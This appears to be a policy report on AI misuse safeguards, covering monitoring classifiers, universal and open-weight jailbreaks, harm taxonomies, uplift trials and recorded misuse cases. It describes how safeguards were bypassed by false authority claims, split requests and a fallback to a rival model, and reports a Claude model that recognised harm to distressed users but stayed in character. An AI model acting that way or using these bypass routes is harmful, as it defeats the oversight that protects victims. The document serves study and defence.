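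OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol have a similar structure. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers monitor its activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while another check determines whether to block it. Separately, fast classifiers detect any mention of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and send the conversation to a reasoning model, which compares the answer with a list of forbidden kinds of help. OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's conversations and can restrict or ban the user.

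On a deliberately difficult set of examples, this monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that each is another chance to catch the attacker. If the monitor missed each exchange 19.4% of the time, as it did with these cyber cases, and the misses were independent, it would miss ten exchanges in a row about once in 13 million attempts.

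With a universal jailbreak, the chances of detecting each exchange are no longer independent. A disguise that hides the first exchange from the monitor will probably hide the next nine, so the chance that all ten escape detection may be close to the chance that one does. For this reason, OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task.

OpenAI's CyberGym experiment gives a rough idea of how much the outer layers add. With one jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks when blocking was off, but only 10.0% when the safeguards were on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, the model solved none with the same jailbreak. This shows that OpenAI fixed this weakness, but not how well the safeguards would resist a different attack.

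OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training the classifiers, so that the layers are less likely to miss the same attacks. Timm and colleagues recommend checking the model's reasoning and activations as well as its text. Disguising an answer may keep a text filter from detecting its content, but the model has to work out that content to write the answer, and signs of it may remain in the reasoning or activations.

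Strong outer layers can also let a developer relax the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests without the outer layers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe responses to 94.3% of severe biological requests, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5's 95.8%. It also handled 98.9% of harmless biology requests without refusing, up from 91.7%. This tradeoff is reasonable while the classifiers work, but it makes the product more dependent on them. OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards, however, so that they block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and acknowledged that this would get in the way of some innocent users.

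### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. Someone who jailbroke the model would then get little of that material from it. Unlike a classifier, this protection stays in the model's parameters when others download them, so it is one of the few available for open-weight models.

In December 2025 AISI reported encouraging early evidence that removing certain harmful sources from the training data could prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, though it was unclear how precisely developers could do this. In October 2026 AISI tested the method on open-weight protein models, which are specialised biology tools rather than chatbots. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily able to withstand further training.

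A person who has a model's parameters can counter the filtering of its training data by collecting the missing material and training the model on it. This is harder than removing a refusal, because the person has to obtain the material and teach the model something new. Filtering is therefore more likely to stop people with little skill or money than a well-equipped laboratory.

Keeping dangerous information out of a model's training is more practical for some dangers than for others. A model can be very useful without training on how to grow a particular pathogen, but one trained on nothing about how software fails would be worse at programming.

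### Why open-weight models are different

Most of the safeguards described above run on the developer's computers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. That person can also remove the model's trained refusals cheaply, as Arditi and colleagues did.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, was easy to break even without such changes. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that it refused every plain request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

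The easiest jailbreak took about 15 minutes. Someone had posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one unchanged. Another took about 45 minutes and exploited the model's tendency to accept a false claim of authority. The third took about 150 minutes and exploited the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues had described, in which a model that has apparently begun to comply tends to continue. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

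Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, without using the released parameters. The company could have put classifiers around that service, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, so the ease of these attacks is not simply a result of releasing the parameters. But the release makes the weakness permanent in every copy people have already downloaded.

The same amount of work can have a longer-lasting effect on an open-weight model than on a closed one. Seven hours of expert work on a closed model may produce a jailbreak that lasts only until the developer notices it. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, and others can use it without repeating the work for as long as they keep the file.

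### The attacker's choice of model

FAR.AI's own work shows how a strong safeguard on one model can lead people to use another. Timm and colleagues got the harmful requests for their tests, and examples of harmful answers to grade against, from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For one of their checks on the requests, they also used open-weight models because proprietary ones often refused.

An attacker can do the same, so the price that matters is the lowest among all the models capable of the task. If both Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 can do the job, the attacker pays about $58, and raising the cost of breaking Fable 5 from $14,000 to $1 million does not change that. Trying several companies' models carries some risk, since each company may notice the attempts, but no company monitors a model running on the attacker's own computer.

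Strong safeguards still matter when only the best models can do the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading models in general ability. On cyber tasks, AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

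Those months are roughly how long safeguards on the best closed models can keep a new ability from someone willing to use an open-weight model, provided that every closed model with the ability is well protected. AISI calls such a delay an adaptation buffer. During it, defenders can use the new models to repair vulnerable software before attackers get the same help. If one leading company releases a model as poorly protected as Grok 4.5 was in July 2026, the delay could disappear for that model's abilities.

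## The kinds of social harm that harmful output can cause

A jailbreak that costs $58 matters only if the resulting output can hurt someone. Insults, scam messages and weapon instructions hurt different people in different ways, so each requires different evidence of harm.

### Three classifications of harm

Much of the work on these harms starts from a classification by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from chatbots that seem human, and wider economic and environmental effects. It also explains how the risks in each area arise. For instance, a model produces toxic language because it imitates its training data, and gives false information because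 a likely sentence is not always true. The four risks under malicious uses depend on someone intending harm, but the other 17 could arise without any jailbreaking.

A shorter version by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, separated risks that researchers had observed in language models from those they only anticipated. It listed disinformation as observed, and fraud and help with cyberattacks as anticipated. Neither version had a heading for biological or chemical weapons, which now dominate much of the debate. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many such lists, used the six areas as its starting framework.

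*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and researchers, uses to grade chatbots on 12 categories of hazardous content. Five are physical hazards, such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons, and five are nonphysical, such as defamation and privacy violations. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings. Each category has a definition that a judge can apply. For example, an answer about violent crime may describe the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it.

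Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop these categories to assess the risk of actual harm. They use "hazard" for a possible source of harm, and "risk" for the combination of the harm's likelihood and severity. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a swimming pool, which is a hazard whether or not anyone drowns in it. A chatbot's grade on AILuminate therefore measures how often it produces hazardous text, but not how often that text injures anyone.

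In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues group risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, such as job losses, which result from society's widespread use of AI. They limited that edition to risks from the most capable systems and dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. A harm's absence from the report therefore doesn't show that they consider it unimportant.

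### Nine kinds of harm

The three classifications overlap, but each has gaps. AILuminate has no category for political manipulation, and neither version of the DeepMind list has a heading for sexual exploitation. The list below combines them. It omits job losses and energy use, which come from the use of models in general, and copyright infringement, which has little to do with the case for jailbreak testing.

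| Kind of harm | Who suffers | How text leads to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and mass-casualty help | Anyone near the attack or, in an epidemic, people anywhere | Someone follows the instructions, obtains materials and carries out an attack |
| Cybercrime | Owners and users of the computers under attack | Someone uses code or advice to break in, steal or disrupt |
| Terrorism and violence | The targets and their communities | A reader acts on incitement or a plan |
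| Fraud | The people and companies that lose money, and anyone the fraudster impersonates | A victim believes a message and sends money or a password |
| Political manipulation | The people misled, and a public that loses trust in what it reads | Messages reach many people and change their beliefs or votes |
| Hate and harassment | The person or group under attack | The target reads the text, or others read it and treat the target worse |
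| Sexual exploitation | The adults and children whom the material depicts | The material violates the person it depicts, and an abuser may use it for blackmail |
| Self-harm | The user, and the user's family | A vulnerable user follows encouragement or a method |
| Privacy loss | The person whom the information concerns | Someone learns an address, secret or password and uses it |

Most of these harms can affect people who have never used the model. Derczynski and colleagues name five groups whom a model's output can harm: the company that provides the model, its developers, people who read the text, people who publish it, and people whom it describes. They consider the last group particularly vulnerable because its members have no control over the text and may not know that it exists.

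Writing harmful text is often a small part of the work of causing harm. A person with correct instructions for a chemical weapon still needs the chemicals. Bengio and colleagues write that in political manipulation, distributing a message often costs more than producing it. A model that makes writing almost free may therefore increase the total harm only slightly, unless it also helps with the expensive steps.

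### Harm in the text and harm through use

Derczynski and colleagues distinguish text that can hurt people just by being read, such as a demeaning stereotype, from text that needs some further action or setting to cause harm, such as instructions for an attack. Defamation damages someone's reputation as soon as others read and believe it. Bengio and colleagues point out that sexual images of children are harmful even when everyone knows that a computer made them.

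Because of this distinction, a jailbreak success rate is a better guide to harm from abuse than to harm from instructions. Each new insult can hurt as much as the first, so the number of abusive answers is a rough guide to the amount of harm. The harm from instructions depends on uplift, which is how much they add to what a reader could already do. Another copy of a bomb recipe adds almost nothing for a reader who has already found one.

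The person who reads a jailbroken chatbot's answer is usually the one who worked to obtain it. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a racist joke and reads it alone is not harmed in the way an innocent user is when a chatbot produces one unprompted. The joke harms others once the user posts it. So for hate and defamation, harm from the text itself is mostly a reason to look for malfunctions in which a chatbot produces such text unprompted. Sexual material about a real person is an exception, because making it already violates that person. Self-harm is another, because a suicidal user who talks a chatbot out of refusing is both the attacker and the victim.

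Some harms fall between the two types. Weidinger and colleagues cite an early OpenAI model, GPT-2, that revealed phone numbers and email addresses without any malicious prompting. The details were already online, so each leak gave little help to anyone willing to search for them. A model that combined a person's address, workplace and daily routine could be far more useful to a stalker, even if every fact were public.

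Other harms depend on quantity. Derczynski and colleagues give the example of someone who writes many fake comments and posts them as the views of real people. Each comment might be a reasonable opinion, so a judge who read them one at a time would find nothing to object to, but a thousand of them can mislead a government about what the public wants.

### When the model acts

A growing number of products let a model act as an agent. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains how the text a model writes leads to actions in these products. A program around the model, called the agent wrapper, sends it the user's request and a list of tools, such as a calendar or a way to run commands on a computer. To use a tool, the model writes a reply in a special format that names the tool. The wrapper recognises the format, runs the tool and returns the result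 to the model, without notifying the user. This repeats until the model can answer the request.

For some crimes, a jailbroken agent removes the need for a person to carry out the model's instructions. A chatbot can explain how to break into a network, but someone must then understand and follow the explanation. An agent with suitable tools might break in itself. It can also run the code it writes, read the error message and try again, so its first attempt need not be correct. Agents help much less with a biological attack, because someone still has to obtain and handle the materials.

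An agent can also do harm that its user never wanted. Mia and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to plant malicious text in an agent's memory during one conversation and have it influence the agent in a later one. Tests of a single prompt and answer, such as version 1.0 of AILuminate, cannot detect this. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes work on a separate standard for agents.

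### A simple model of expected harm

One way to compare such different harms is to estimate the average damage per year:

expected harm = attempts × chance of compliance × chance the answer is correct × chance it adds to what was already available × chance someone acts on it × damage.

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The fifth factor, for example, is the chance that someone acts on an answer, given that it was correct and added something new. The figures in the next table are invented, and chosen so that a frequent minor harm and a rare catastrophe come out equal.

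| | Scam messages | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Chance the model complies | 50% | 5% |
| Chance the answer is correct or usable | 80% | 20% |
| Chance it adds to what was available | 10% | 10% |
| Chance someone acts on it | 25% | 0.1% |
| Average damage when someone does | $100 | $10 billion |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$1 million** | **$1 million** |

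The estimated harm from scams comes mostly from the number of attempts, which lead to 10,000 extra scams a year, each doing little damage. A biological attack is expected only once in 10,000 years when the other five factors are combined, so that estimate depends mostly on how much damage one attack would do.

The scam estimate is also easier to check than the biological attack estimate. Banks and police can count scams, so a year of records would show whether the estimate was badly wrong. Nobody can wait for enough biological attacks to check the other estimate the same way. If its figures for attempts, added information and action were each wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the true value could be as low as $1,000 or as high as $1 billion.

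A universal jailbreak that raised compliance to 100% would increase the expected harm from scams from $1 million to $2 million, and the expected harm from biological attacks from $1 million to $20 million. Jailbreaks therefore increase harm by the largest proportion where a model would otherwise refuse reliably. They make much less difference if an open-weight model gives the same answer freely, because the jailbroken answer then adds little to what was already available.

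The formula treats the number of attempts as fixed, but a helpful model may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) allows for this. It estimates the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success in nine cyberattack scenarios, first with negligible use of AI and then with AI of a given ability. Human experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, and language models played the experts for the other eight. Current AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

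The time a jailbreak takes can be part of such a model too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers people who try to make a dangerous pathogen, starting from how long each is willing to spend and how likely each would be to succeed in that time without AI. If jailbreaking the assistant takes longer than its help saves, the assistant adds nothing to the danger. The seven expert hours that AISI spent on one model's biological safeguards are few compared with the months of laboratory work that a good answer might save.

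In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the research organisation GovAI supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI estimates that this would result in 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

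That is 100,000 times the invented figure for a biological attack. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar middle estimates, but all of them were highly uncertain. The estimate also assumes a large uplift and is not evidence that any model provides one. Uplift is hard to measure, partly because laboratory work depends on practical skill that people seldom write down, as experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026).

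### Disagreement about what is harmful

The formula assumes agreement about which answers are harmful, but people often disagree, for example about political persuasion. Bengio and colleagues distinguish persuasion by honest argument from manipulation, which they define as influencing people without their full awareness, but they report that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart. In one experiment with 2,190 people, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome that result but be less pleased if the same ability were used to spread a conspiracy theory, and someone who believes in one might object to the original experiment.

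Standards also differ between countries and communities. Derczynski and colleagues note that blasphemy is still illegal in many places, and that members of some online forums happily describe themselves in terms that outsiders find offensive. Meanings also change. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of "queer", a slur that the people it targeted have reclaimed. AILuminate applies the same rules everywhere, which makes its grades comparable, but those rules will fit some societies better than others.

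AILuminate's judges check whether medical, legal, financial or electoral advice carries a disclaimer, not whether it is true. A chatbot therefore fails if it tells a voter the correct polling place without a disclaimer, but passes if it gives the wrong dose of a medicine with a warning to consult a doctor. Under this rule, judges don't need expertise in all four fields, but the grade will mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of danger.

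Legitimate research poses a harder problem because historians, for example, need to quote propaganda. AILuminate allows hateful material in educational contexts and general information that a search engine would provide. An answer fails if it goes beyond common knowledge to enable a crime, for example by assembling public facts into a plan. This is a sensible place to draw the line, since a would-be attacker may not be able to assemble the plan alone.

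AILuminate also makes an exception for fiction, so a character in a story may encourage a bank robbery. Such an exception can safely cover what characters believe and urge each other to do, but not working instructions, because a robber can use them just as well from a story as from a manual. Attackers often use fictional scenarios to get such instructions.

### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal causes social harm too. A model may refuse to answer a nurse who asks about overdoses, or a woman who wants to know whether her former partner has put tracking software on her phone. Filters against hate can also silence the people they are supposed to protect. Weidinger and colleagues report that tools for removing toxic language disproportionately misclassify what people from marginalised groups write, and Derczynski and colleagues mention that such tools are more likely to label African-American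 English toxic by mistake.

Refusing requests wrongly also affects security. Rescorla observes that systems sometimes refuse innocent requests, which gives users a reason to try again. When honest users learn to reword a request until it works, they become harder to distinguish from attackers by monitoring accounts for repeated attempts.

Because malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each malicious one. If each wrong refusal costs an honest user $10 worth of time, blocking one malicious request costs honest users about $1,050.

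Whether that cost is worth paying depends on the harm prevented. In the invented example above, the model answers five requests a year about biological attacks, each with an expected harm of $200,000, and 500,000 requests for scam messages, each with an expected harm of $2. If malicious requests are equally rare in both subjects, the filter costs far less than the harm it prevents in biology, but far more than the harm it prevents from scams. At the 0.05% wrong-refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its newer classifiers, the cost would fall to about $53 per malicious request, which is still far more than the $2 of harm from a scam request.

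For scams, it may therefore be cheaper to act after the model has answered, for example through banks' checks on unusual payments. Rescorla recommends focusing on these later stages because sophisticated users can turn to open-weight models whatever the developers of closed models block.

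## Trials of whether AI help makes people more capable of harm

Researchers measure uplift with trials in which some people have a model, others have only the internet, and both groups attempt the same task.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with a chosen level of skill, usually novices, and randomly assign each to a group that works with or without a model. Without random assignment, the people with a model might be keener or more able to begin with. In the most careful trials, the researchers register their analysis plan in advance, and the graders don't know which group produced each piece of work. The difference between the groups' success rates is an estimate of uplift.

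Researchers can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, and a trial that taught them how would increase the number of people who can. Researchers therefore choose a harmless task that needs similar abilities, or ask for a written plan that nobody carries out.

The results also depend on whether the researchers switch off the model's safeguards. A trial without safeguards measures roughly the most that a perfect jailbreak could add, because participants get the model's help freely. When the safeguards stay on, participants have to accept refusals or get past them, as an attacker would. Only this second kind of trial can measure what people gain by jailbreaking, and to do so it would need to compare people who try to get past a refusal with people who give up.

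### Novices in a real laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work, according to a post for the research organisation METR (2026) by a researcher on the largest public trial of that question.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. After four hours of training in how to use language models, each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other 76 had the internet with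 AI tools blocked. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested how much the models could help with few safeguards in place.

The tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The cells, bacteria and virus were harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that completing them all would not produce anything dangerous.

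| Task | Completed with models | Completed with internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
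| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |

(The rates for liquids, DNA, the virus and RNA follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.)

Four people with models and five without them completed the core set. Every interval in the table includes zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

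This is limited evidence that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core set, but fewer did. With so few finishing, a trial of this size would have detected a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

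Other results point to a modest benefit. People with models completed the cell task about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at it, against 63% of those without, a significant difference. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered.

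The models helped most with routine procedures. On the DNA task, participants who used them asked for materials sooner but were no quicker to ask for the correct ones, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Handling cells without contaminating them may be easier to learn from a video than from text.

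GovAI's estimate of deaths from bioterrorism assumed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus. Hong and colleagues' result is evidence against so large an uplift from mid-2025 models, at least for novices given eight weeks. The upper end of their interval for the core set was 6.9 percentage points, even though they supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the work.

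### Larger gains on computers and on paper

Novices gained much more from models on computer-based tasks than on hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

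On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28%, novices without them 5%, and experts without them 22%. The two groups of novices scored about the same on only one test, a long virology exercise. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for it, so models could not help by finding it. This suggests that part of the gain on the other tests came from faster searching. On most of the tests, models working alone outscored the novices who used them, so novices were missing some of the available help even before any laboratory work.

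The safeguards were on in this trial. Zhang and colleagues used automated analysis of what participants wrote and found no sign of difficulty with safeguards for 89.6% of those with access to models. They conclude that safeguards hardly hinder such use. The evidence for that is thin, since a model may answer an exam-style virology question without a jailbreak, and someone who reworded a question once might not mention it. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting models.

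AISI found a similar gain in written work. Non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The change in success rate depends on how many would have succeeded without AI. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a success rate of 10% to 34%, or one of 50% to 82%. When reporting this result, AISI did not say whether the models' safeguards were on.

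Few developers had run their own trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

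With groups this small, one able participant can change the result. In a group of eight, one person scoring 80 out of 100 instead of 40 raises the average by five points. A plan can also earn most of the marks and still fail because one step is missing.

Anthropic later tested people with more training. In its 2026 trials of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level expertise worked on virology protocols and on plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. In one comparison, those with a model earned 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with only the internet. But nobody in the catastrophic-scenario trial produced a plan that the expert graders considered fully workable. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, reports, among other weaknesses, that the model favoured complicated approaches over practical ones and could not reliably tell workable plans from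 unworkable ones.

### Good advice and successful experiments

AISI reports that the best models score almost 90% higher than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This is a relative difference. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, which would put the best models at about 83%. The test used written questions, and other language models graded the answers.

To use such advice, a person has to notice that something went wrong, describe it well enough to get the right answer, and then carry out the fix. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice manages the description half the time and the fix half the time. Advice that is right 83% of the time then solves 21% of the problems, and advice that is right 44% of the time solves 11%. A 39-point gap in the accuracy of the advice becomes a 10-point gap in problems solved in the laboratory.

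AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation does not show that the extra use helped, because keen participants may both use the model more and work harder. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

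### Cyberattacks with the safeguards on

For cyberattacks, a stand-in task can be much closer to the real one, because a practice network can run the same software as a target. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run such a trial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three series of challenges, each covering a complete attack. Half the participants had models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

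Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it among novices, and five points higher among people with technical skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that the models mainly helped people get started rather than helping at every stage.

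Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, or about one in five AI users, needed three or more further attempts. Aguirre and colleagues say that the refusals made participants less efficient, but the trial had no group using unprotected models, so it cannot show how much uplift the safeguards prevented. It is still more relevant to the question about jailbreaks than the laboratory trial, because its participants had to deal with refusals in order to get help.

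### Newer models, trained people and more time

All the larger trials used models from 2025. Hong and colleagues' participants got the last model, Claude Opus 4.1, in the final week. It is more than a year older than the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that held people back on the DNA task. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a leading model could do.

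It is less clear how the results would change for trained people. A biologist can recognise a wrong sequence and ask a better question, so the same model may help a biologist more than a student. But a biologist also needs less help, and in the cyber trial the estimated gains were smaller for the more skilled participants. Anthropic's trials suggest that AI help improves experts' written work, but none of the large trials has tested whether it also improves their laboratory work.

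A determined attacker could also spend longer than the roughly 150 hours that Hong and colleagues allowed. The people with models were ahead on most of the intermediate steps, so more of them might have finished with another few months, although the internet group would have kept learning too. But a real attacker would also have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention and join the steps together, which the trial left out. A model might help with those tasks as well, and only the trials of written plans have touched on them.

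### How Anthropic judges biological risk

Companies have to decide on safeguards before such questions are settled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines the company's two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of these kinds. OpenAI also has two levels, High and Critical, and placed GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for biological research, at High.

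In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It made the same decision about Opus 5 in July and, again with some uncertainty, about Mythos 5.1 in September.

The CB-1 decisions are consistent with Hong and colleagues' result. They concern newer models and people with some technical background, and they are partly precautionary. A company that waited for a significant laboratory result might not act until after the model had helped someone cause harm.

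For CB-2, Anthropic combines human assessments with automated tests. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to design RNA sequences. The decision depends heavily on a few experts, who judge whether the model's ideas and strategic judgment match those of a leading researcher. Their judgments can cover abilities that no automatic score measures, but other experts might disagree with them, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

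In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model in early 2026 but thought the company's process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. One reason for doubt is that such tests could miss a sudden jump in ability. Experts who have watched several models fail in familiar ways may look for the same failures in the next one, and an automated test that every recent model passes cannot measure further improvement.

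A laboratory trial would be a more direct check, but it is too slow to use in deciding whether to release a model. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5.

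## Recorded misuse of deployed models

Records of misuse show what people have tried to do with released models, and sometimes whom they hurt, whereas trials measure how much a model helps with a task that researchers have chosen. These records come from developers' investigations of their own users, interviews with former members of an armed group, press reports and lawsuits.

Whether a case of misuse involved a jailbreak depends on how the user got the model's help. If a model refuses a request and then answers it once the user gives a false reason, the false reason was a crude jailbreak. If the model would have done the same work for any customer, no jailbreak was needed, however bad the user's purpose. A user can also split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless, or take a refused request to a less strict model.

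### Anthropic's investigations

The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical, so they cannot show how common each kind of misuse is.

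In one fraud case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude wrote the messages for about three in four of the profiles, and users bought in-app coins to keep talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The studio also hired people to make video calls to convince suspicious users that the profiles were real.

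The studio did not need a jailbreak, because its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companionship app and no single conversation revealed the business behind it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character anyway. With better training, Claude might have ended those conversations, but training would have done little about the rest, in which Claude had no sign that anything was wrong.

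A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests. The group got others through by concealing what the software was for and spreading the work over many sessions, so that no one session revealed the whole project. It test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members were asking Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon. But the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so it could keep using that software after its accounts were banned.

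In a Chinese surveillance case, a user with links to a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on potential unrest, and Claude refused. The user tried again with different prompts, and Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens and sorted them into categories such as close monitoring and coercive questioning. Anthropic does not report what happened to them. The jailbreak was evidently not difficult. The case was one of three linked operations, and in another, Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

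In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request to Claude about a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had added a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days and improved the fallback. Claude wrote much of the new code because the developer described it as a fix for over-refusal.

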